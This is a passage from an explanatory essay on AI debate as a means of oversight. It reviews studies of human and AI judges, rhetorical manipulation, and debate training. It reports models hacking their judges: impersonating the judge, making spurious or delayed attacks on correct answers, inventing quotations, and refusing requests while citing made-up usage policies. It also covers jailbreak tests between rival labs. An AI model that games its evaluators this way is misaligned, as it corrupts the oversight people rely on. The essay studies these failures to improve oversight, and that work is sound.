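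The critic also helped less when the judge needed less help. Elasky and colleagues kept the Qwen3.5 debates on programming but changed the judge's size and instructions:

| Judge | Instructions | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Smaller | Simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 |
| Larger | Original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| Larger | Simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 83.9 |

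Scores after debate barely changed, but consultancy scores rose from 69 to 82, cutting debate's lead from 14 points to a statistically insignificant 2. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and look for a counterexample, which led the smaller judge to reject correct answers. About half of the original 14-point gain came from comparing debate with a judge whose instructions made it less accurate.

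Adding a second consultant helped judges less than adding a critic. It didn't significantly improve the verdicts of the larger of two Qwen judges, and it made the smaller one's worse. Jiang and colleagues found that judges did better with two separate advisers than with a debate, but the results may not conflict, because that study kept only cases in which the advisers disagreed. Two consultants from the same model may often agree, including when both are wrong. In both studies, an independent second opinion seems to have been more useful than the argument that followed it.

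Debate can also score badly because the answer key is wrong. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges approved 90% of programs labelled incorrect after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues traced much of the problem to the tasks and found faults in 646 of the 1,140. One task asked for every date in a range, including the first and last. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the automatic test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge approved them, so both programs and the judge's approval counted as wrong.

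### Can debate correct people's beliefs?

Judges may already have made up their minds about contested factual claims. Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19 to test whether debate still helps such judges. They recruited 34 people who held mainstream views about the disease and 34 who were sceptical of those views. Each judge gave a verdict on a claim, read three rounds of argument by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and gave a second verdict. Judges could ask questions during the exchange, and the AI systems could cite scientific sources.

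The two groups started out about equally accurate, at 64% and 62%. General views about COVID-19 don't settle every specific claim. For example, someone who trusts masks might wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks filter out less than surgical ones.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

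Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for the mainstream group because consultancy lowered their accuracy by 7.5 points and raised the sceptics' by 5. When a consultant argued against a correct initial verdict, mainstream judges abandoned it 60% of the time and sceptics 39% of the time. The sceptics' improvement after debate fits the earlier evidence that people often accept corrections that go against their side.

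Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is lower when people are confident in correct verdicts and doubtful of wrong ones. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Reporting 50% confidence every time would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects. It paired true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to believe that the United States only researched them in the 1970s than that it banned supersonic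 passenger flights. Each person judged one exchange, in which copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements.

Among 92 people who read a debate, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it, so accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who had a consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

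The 16-point rise probably overstates the usual effect of debate. The group started below 50%, so even people who changed their answers at random would have improved on average. Carro and colleagues had another 232 people judge debates before discussing them with others. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%.

Debate's lead over consultancy is also less certain. The debate group finished nine points ahead, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. The stronger evidence for debate is that it moved far more people toward the truth than away from it, while consultancy did not.

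Among people who began with a false general belief, debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate test, people read a debate on one question and then answered another question about the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether the debate changed their broader beliefs.

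### Why AI judges gained less

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges weaker than the debaters. Most did not become significantly more accurate:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
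| People (92 participants) | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The paper's title is therefore right about who improved, but most of these models were much more accurate before the debate than people were after it. The relevant facts were probably in their training data, so they had less to learn from the debate.

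To give the models more room to improve, the researchers instructed them to hold either a true or a false general belief about each subject. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no overall gain. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it was given a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it was given a false one.

A model assigned a point of view is a poor imitation of a stubborn person. Each model had instructions to answer from that point of view, but also to change its mind if it heard strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

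Rahman and colleagues had more encouraging results with AI judges. GPT-4o judges that imitated the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate after debates whose debaters knew those backgrounds, compared with 70.1% for people. All five types of judge, including people, did better with debate than with consultancy, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 in Carro and colleagues' study did not. One likely reason is that Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters sources to cite, so their judges could learn something new. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only on AI judges, so their evidence about people's beliefs is limited to COVID-19.

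The gap in ability between debaters and judge may also matter. Carro and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Jiang and colleagues' results partly fit this. Cooperation beat debate for their weakest judges, but debate did slightly better for stronger ones. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, a stronger judge gained little from debate because it could spot most errors alone.

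Together, these results suggest that debate helps most when a judge couldn't find an error alone but can recognise it once someone points it out. Human judges are harder to explain this way, because they improved even though they were probably further below the debaters in ability than most of the AI judges were. They may have gained more because they knew so little about the subjects, or because people and models read arguments differently.

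### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

Debaters may also be able to manipulate the judge with rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with debates about four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story.

The researchers wrote an ordinary debate for each story, then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques:

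- leaning on information from early in the debate, which people tend to overweight
- using logical fallacies
- using technical or legal jargon
- making the speeches longer

Sometimes the side accusing the culprit used the technique, and sometimes the side accusing the innocent suspect did. Including the four originals, there were 68 debates, and 369 people each judged one.

On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise split evenly and only the false side used a technique, the share of judges who were right would fall from 50% to about 41%. The effects might cancel out if both sides used one, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

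The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant alone. Longer speeches had the largest estimate, but they also contained an extra supporting reason, so some judges may have responded to that reason rather than the length.

The debates were also unusually manipulative. Liu and colleagues first tested each rewritten debate on six AI models and kept rewriting it until at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already influenced an AI judge, and ordinary persuasive writing may have less effect. But training could similarly select for influence, since it rewards debaters for whatever wins.

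Speaking order seemed to matter even more, but the difference may have come from the stories themselves. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, and the mysteries in the first pair may have been easier to solve.

Noticing the manipulation may offer some protection. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, they identified it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

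Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. This suggests judges should look for claims they can check, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether telling them to would help. Judges who were better at solving mysteries may also have been more likely to cite physical evidence.

### More judges

Irving and colleagues suggested reducing such errors by taking a majority vote. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 65% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 35%.

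Carro and colleagues tested majority voting by sorting judges into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%, only two more groups. Individual judges were right about 59% of the time after the debate. At that accuracy, a majority of three independent judges would be right about 63% of the time, which is close to the result for unweighted voting.

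Discussing a debate in small groups after reading it didn't make people more accurate. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Confidence before any discussion was more useful for identifying correct verdicts. Across the human debate experiments, judges who reported confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. A supervisor could use only the confident verdicts, but would then have to leave many questions undecided.

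The main effect of discussion among AI judges was that some judges in the minority gave in. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Forcing the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

Panels that mixed different models did better. In three-judge panels, a lone judge now gave in more often when wrong than when right. In seven-judge panels, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Each judge in these mixed panels was also given a different personal background, so it is unclear whether the models or the backgrounds helped. Simply increasing a panel from three judges to seven brought no reliable improvement.

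Voting also offers little protection against rhetoric that affects every judge in the same way. If a debater defending the false answer uses a technique that lowers each judge's accuracy from 50% to 41%, a majority of three will be right only about 37% of the time, even if the judges decide independently.

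## What do AI systems learn when trained to win debates?

In most of the experiments so far, the debaters were existing models following instructions, and losing one debate didn't change how they argued the next. Training is a harder test of the judge, because the model tries many arguments and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that win. Suppose a judge accepts any wrong answer that contains a certain phrase. If an untrained model uses the phrase once in 1,000 answers, tests with that model will hardly reveal the weakness. A model in training can use the phrase by chance, earn a reward for it and end up using it in every answer.

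Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that ordinary tests were a poor guide to how judges perform in training. They taught small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models to score well with the small judges. Some models learned a trick that fooled the larger judge too. They refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and added an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. A small Llama model using this trick beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1. In a debate, an opponent's job would be to tell the judge that the policy didn't exist, but nobody had that job here.

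### Right answers and right verdicts

Debate training can improve the proposer's answers while making the judge's verdicts worse. Developers mostly care about the answers, because they plan to use the trained model without a debate. Kenton and colleagues keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so they accept that the critic "may lie" during training if this teaches the proposer to answer correctly.

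Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, points out that a judge can be wrong often and still teach the proposer to be right. The judge only has to favour right answers on average. To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose three judges each assess 100 answers, of which 80 are right:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | Correlation with the truth |
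|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 80% | 0.33 |
| Harsh | 32 of 80 (40%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 50% | 0.25 |
| Fooled | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 74% | 0 |

The lenient and harsh judges both accept right answers 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so they give the proposer the same incentive to be right, even though only half of the harsh judge's verdicts are correct. The fooled judge is correct 74% of the time, but it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the proposer gains nothing by being right.

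The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues use to detect judge hacking. Let TP be the number of right answers accepted, TN wrong answers rejected, FP wrong answers accepted and FN right answers rejected. The coefficient is then

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

For the harsh judge, the coefficient is (32 × 18 − 2 × 48) / √(34 × 80 × 20 × 66), or about 0.25. A perfect judge would score 1. Kenton and colleagues count a fall in the coefficient during training as judge hacking.

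### An early success with hidden texts

Radhakrishnan trained a model to debate in 2023 but found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael were the first to achieve one, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained on human verdicts.

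Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a consultant did not improve it. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the stories as they did before training. Their replies to each other seem to have mattered little, since the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants who never saw each other's arguments.

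Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to defend, so their experiment could show that verdicts improved, but not whether training teaches a model to choose right answers.

### Training a proposer against a critic

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, let the proposer choose its own answer. In an experiment published in August 2026, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The model initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge, which was then supervising a stronger system.

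The same model played both proposer and critic, and each role's reward was its share of the judge's votes. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the model without a critic, so that the judge read only the proposer's solution. In a third version, they rewarded the model for matching the true answers, to estimate what an almost perfect judge could achieve. In the other two versions, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

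Without a critic, the judge's votes became more favourable while its verdicts became less reliable. The proposer's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. The proposer had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

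With a critic, the correlation between verdicts and truth held steady for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. On problems kept out of training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between training on the judge's votes alone and training on the true answers, which is the 45% that Kenton and colleagues report.

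That percentage is less certain than it looks, because the 77.3% comes from a single training run. If the true figure were 75.9%, the lower end of its estimated range, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

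The steadiness of the judge matters more than the two-point gain. Comparing peak accuracy assumes that developers can stop training at the best moment, but finding that moment requires knowing the true answers, which they don't on most tasks that need a judge. They would see the reward still rising after accuracy had begun to fall, and might keep training as a result. A method that reaches good accuracy and stays there is much safer when the true answers are unknown.

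### Why the critics needed word limits

This steadiness depended on a length limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic's objections became much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long criticisms. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, as one would expect if right answers lost almost as often as wrong ones, because the proposer could then learn little from the verdicts.

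Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced the critic's reward if it wrote more. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limits could also exclude some valid objections. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters trained this way will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

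Even with the limits, the critic learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, as well as to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. The reward for winning votes overrode even instructions to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions.

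Training also overrode instructions to give wrong answers. When Kenton and colleagues gave the proposer this instruction, it obeyed at first, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After enough training, it stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as without it. The same change occurred without a critic, so debate wasn't the cause. A model with a learned tendency to mislead might also be much harder to correct than one following a prompt.

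### When the critic attacks correct answers

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, but their critic learned to exploit the judge. The proposer's answers improved over training, and when the judge was weak, they improved more with a critic than without one. But the judge rejected correct answers more and more often, because the critic attacked every solution in harsh, emotive language.

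In one format, the critic had a second turn after the proposer's rebuttal. The critic learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, and then to denounce it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps. With a stronger judge, rejections of correct answers rose more slowly.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
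|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model |
| Problems | Hard for the model at the start | Nearly mastered at the start |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer if there is a rebuttal | Critic |
| Proposer's answers | Improved, then held steady | Improved |
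| Judge's verdicts | Stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic | Rejected more and more correct answers |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems, most of which the Qwen model could already solve. They think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning. Easy problems could plausibly encourage spurious criticism. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic has a real error to report in only one debate in ten and must attack a correct solution to win any of the others.

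The length of the critiques is at least as likely an explanation, since Kenton and colleagues' critic dominated when it had no word limit. Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in their main format, where it didn't dominate. But their critic never had a second turn, so it couldn't learn to agree first and attack later.

The two teams also measured the judge differently. Wells and colleagues counted correct verdicts, while the other team used a correlation coefficient, which falls less when a judge becomes harsher toward everything. In the invented example, replacing the lenient judge with the harsh one cuts correct verdicts from 80% to 50% but lowers the correlation only from 0.33 to 0.25. Some of the difference between the studies' results may therefore come from the choice of measure.

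The harsh judge in that example also suggests how answers could improve while verdicts got worse. If the critic's attacks make the judge reject more solutions, both right and wrong, but the judge still accepts a right solution more often than a wrong one, the proposer still gains by being right. That advantage could disappear with further training if the critic became equally persuasive against both. Wells and colleagues based their main results on one run of each design, so they can't show how often right solutions keep the advantage.

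### Selecting the best arguments instead of training

Training runs are expensive, and their results are hard to interpret because everything changes at once. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute called best-of-N selection. A model writes N versions of an argument, and the researchers keep the one the judge prefers. Selection resembles training because both make winning arguments more common. It also lets researchers strengthen the proposer and the critic separately.

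Arcadia Alignment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and several weaker models as judges. The 28 questions came from programming, grid puzzles and computer-checked mathematical proofs. For each question, the debater wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique.

Without a critic, selecting the programs that the judge liked best made them more likely to win but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy and reduced judge hacking on the proofs. But selecting the most damaging of ten critiques had no detectable advantage over using an ordinary one. If this holds in training, most of the benefit may come from having a critic at all, and little from training the critic to win.

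A more persuasive critique isn't always more accurate. In one of Arcadia Alignment's examples, a program uses the wrong formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. For a walk that starts at the middle of three points in a row, the formula gives 6 steps, but the correct average is 5. One critique calculated 6, decided that the formula worked in this case, and left the judge thinking the program had a 59% chance of being correct. Another calculated 4, announced a "definitive" counterexample, and brought the judge's estimate down to zero. The judge reached the right verdict, but the winning critique's arithmetic was wrong. The same kind of confident mistake could presumably convince a judge to reject a correct program.

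Selection is also a weaker test than training. It can find only arguments that the model already sometimes produces, and it works on one question at a time, so it can't discover a trick that works across thousands of questions. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that such tricks matter, since rewards from their AI judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from the true answers did. The team suggests that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

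Debate with an untrained critic also went less well for them than for Arcadia Alignment. In preliminary runs, it did no better than training without a critic. An untrained critic may be enough until the proposer learns to get past it.

### Penalising spurious criticism

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues still described preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as "an open challenge". Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. But it is difficult to decide who was right. If the same judge decides, the critic may be able to fool it about whether the objection was spurious too.

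The closest evidence comes from *RLAC* (2025). In its training method, a critic names one likely error in a text or program, and an outside checker tests whether the error is real. If it is, the critic earns a reward, and if not, the model that produced the work does. After this training, 89% of the facts in biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model were correct, up from 65%. A method that checked every fact reached 87% and needed nearly six times as many checks. The training also modestly improved scores on programming tests.

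The results depended on the checker. When the experimenters replaced its findings with random ones, training left a smaller model's biographies slightly less accurate than before. For the biographies, the checker could consult Wikipedia. Developers want to use debate where no such reference exists, so the results show that honest criticism is worth rewarding but not how to identify it in those cases.

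*RLAC* also supports training the critic. On programming tasks, the share of an untrained critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42% to 34% over three rounds, as the other model learned to avoid them. A critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. The final programs improved only slightly, with 93.3% passing one standard set of tests compared with 92.1%.

Rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict may not be enough if the judge is hard to persuade. Kenton and colleagues gave a critic this reward, whether the correct verdict required attacking a solution or defending it, and the critic improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded the same model for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so well. The model could tell which solutions were right but struggled to persuade the judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because the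 judge rarely changed its verdict.

### Changing who speaks last

Wells and colleagues also suggest having both debaters make their final statements at the same time, so that neither can save an attack for when the other can't answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) gives this some indirect support. With untrained debaters and AI judges, it found that taking turns favours the second speaker compared with speaking simultaneously.

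People may respond to order differently. Human judges of the detective-story debates did better when the truthful side spoke first, perhaps partly because of the stories used. Liu and colleagues found a wider gap in the debates without added rhetoric, where judges were right 75% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. Statements written simultaneously still appear on the page in some order, so designers would also need to vary which one the judge reads first. A critic has to see a solution before criticising it, so only the later statements can be simultaneous.

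A simpler change is to let the proposer reply to the critic and speak last. Kenton and colleagues found that this rebuttal didn't help with their normal judge, but did help when they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With the weakened judge, the critic relied on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the proposer's solution. Adding the rebuttal made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought the proposer's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

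The rebuttals were not especially honest. The proposer learned to accuse the critic and to use bold type and capital letters. Kenton and colleagues call the result a tentative point in favour of longer debates, because the judge did better despite these tactics.

In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, rebuttals improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Elasky and colleagues found that further replies made almost no difference when the debaters had not been trained or selected, so rebuttals may help only once critics have learned to mislead. Wells and colleagues saw delayed attacks in a format that included a rebuttal but let the critic speak again after it, so a rebuttal may offer little protection unless it comes last.

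### Beyond checkable answers

The two main training experiments used only mathematics problems with known answers. Arcadia Alignment added programs, puzzles and formal proofs, which a computer can also check. The exceptions are mostly reading comprehension tasks, used by Arnesen and colleagues and by Guan and Hou. Guan and Hou's small models learned little from prover-estimator training. Nobody in these studies trained debaters on the tasks that most need a judge, such as open-ended research or decisions that involve competing values.

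Debate might work less well on such tasks. A judge can usually check a mathematical objection by recalculating a step, but may have to assess an objection to a research plan by how convincing it sounds. However, Kenton and colleagues note that their own setup was harder for the judge in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. Even if a critic exposed a real flaw in a solution, the judge would still have to work out whether the answer was correct.

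Measuring success would also be harder. For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model, kept out of training, as a substitute for the truth. But when small models trained with small judges learned to invent usage policies, the inventions also fooled gpt-oss-120b, the stronger model meant to provide the true verdict. If debate training taught a similar trick, the stronger model's verdicts might show an improvement that hadn't happened.

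## Which conditions carry over to AI debate, and which fail?

Rivalry works badly when everyone who checks a claim makes the same mistakes. For example, both the small judges and the larger one accepted invented usage policies. Human rivals and AI debaters differ in how independent their knowledge is, and in several other conditions, but not all of these differences make debate less likely to work.

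| Condition | Human rivals | AI debaters | Does debate supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed interests | Often share a weakness or fear retaliation | One gains what the other loses | By design |
| Choice of target | Attack famous opponents and spare allies | A critic examines every answer in training | By design |
| Independent knowledge | Have their own staff, records and sources | Are usually two copies of one model | No, and only in part if the models differ |
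| Checkable claims | Prices, but rarely intentions | Quotations and sums, but rarely research judgements | In part |
| A price for lying | Fines, perjury charges, lost reputation | A lost debate, if the judge notices | No, unless the rules add one |
| An alert audience | Often too trusting | The judge hears an objection but may not check it | In part |
| An audience without a stake | Courts usually, voters rarely | The judge has no party but may share the debaters' errors | In part |
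| A small gap in ability | Common between lawyers and judges | The debaters may far outmatch the judge | No, debate has to work without it |

### Fewer reasons to keep quiet

Zero-sum reward removes most of the reasons human rivals have to stay silent. A critic in training has no product or voters to protect. It also can't leave the criticism to another critic, as candidates in a crowded race can.

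The effort needed to prove a claim can also discourage human rivals, but an AI critic faces no penalty for effort unless developers impose one, as Kenton and colleagues did when criticisms exceeded the word limit.

The debaters might still cooperate to deceive the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) sets this possibility aside in its experiments. The reward gives the debaters no reason to collude, because their two shares always add up to the same total. But a system that had acquired an aim besides reward might accept losing a debate to advance it, and a copy of that system would probably have the same aim.

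Debate also largely prevents selective checking. PolitiFact concentrated on famous politicians, whereas a critic assigned to every answer can't skip obscure answers or those of its allies. Some selection remains, because developers choose the training questions and the model has no opponent when it answers questions after training. The critic also chooses which fault to raise, and its reward favours the one most likely to sway the judge, which may not be the most serious. If the answer has no fault, the same reward encourages the critic to invent one, as trained critics have learned to do.

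### When both debaters have the same blind spot

AT&T could challenge T-Mobile's arithmetic because it had its own staff and knew its own prices. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic was the same model as the proposer. One copy can often catch another's slip, since a model's output varies between attempts. But if the model learned something false in training, both copies share the error. The critic might still attack a claim based on that error, because it is rewarded for attacking, but it couldn't identify what was wrong. The judge would have little reason to take that objection more seriously than a spurious one.

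A formula from survey statistics gives a sense of how much independence is at stake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used it to work out how many independent votes a panel of AI judges is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In this formula, k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if r is 0 and as one vote if r is 1. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the correlation between copies of the same model was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula, nine Qwen3 copies count as about one vote and nine MiniMax copies as about 1.4. Those copies all had the same instructions, so two debaters told to disagree will differ more in what they argue, but they still draw on the same knowledge.

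Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because their errors still overlap. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The two models with the most similar errors came from different companies, Anthropic and Google.

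Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed about many of the questions. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on another test, which had fixed right answers. By a rougher estimate, panels of ten people were worth four to six votes on the sentence questions.

Larger comparisons show that the problem grows as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

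Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. For example, two independent models that each get 80% of four-option questions right will both be right 64% of the time and will choose the same wrong answer about 1% of the time, so they should agree on about 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 83%, their similarity is 0.51. Similarity rose with accuracy, so better models made fewer mistakes but had more of the remaining ones in common. Those remaining mistakes are the ones that a debate between strong models would need to expose.

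The results of *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggest that debate might still recover correct answers that voting loses. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Voting doesn't take reasons into account, but in a debate a lone model with the right answer could cite the statute that proves it. But some of the lone right answers were probably lucky guesses, and a model that guessed would have no statute to cite. Goel and colleagues list debate among the settings where researchers still need to study the effects of similarity between models.

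### When rival laboratories test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI, rivals with separate models, each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and they published their results at the same time.

OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better than its own o3 model at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found o3 the most robust, but found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more willing to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed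 instructions for making drugs. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

Each company could hope to win customers by publicising the other's faults. But each knew that its rival's report would appear on the same day, and neither could repeat the exercise without the other's cooperation. Both would gain by looking responsible and lose if the public decided that AI models in general were unsafe. The companies therefore had much weaker reasons to attack each other than a zero-sum reward provides.

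OpenAI's report fits those incentives. It was generous to Claude, and OpenAI disclosed in it that some comparisons might be unfair. For instance, OpenAI had written the prompts for one test to attack its own models, so Claude's good score there could be misleading. After allowing for the automatic grader's mistakes, OpenAI found that Claude matched o3 in one of the jailbreak tests.

OpenAI was less specific about its own faults. In its summary, it named o3 when describing how well its models had done in Anthropic's tests, but didn't say which models had the weaknesses it discussed, including cooperation with misuse, flattery of users and invented facts. It said it was already working on most of these weaknesses and that GPT-5, launched earlier that month, was better. The summary linked to Anthropic's full report.

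Anthropic had the opposite incentives, with good reason to publish the findings about misuse and little reason to advertise how often Claude refused to answer. Both companies also had a reason to limit the exercise to released models, because a fault in an unreleased one could reveal their plans or delay a launch. These incentives are not evidence that either company hid a result.

The exercise does show that a separate rival brings its own ideas about where to look, which two copies of one model can't offer. OpenAI noted that some of Anthropic's tests, including those on whistleblowing, covered more specialised areas than its own usual tests. But no judge decided between the two companies, and outsiders couldn't easily repeat internal tests on models with relaxed safeguards, so readers mostly had to trust both reports.

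### Questions that experts can't settle

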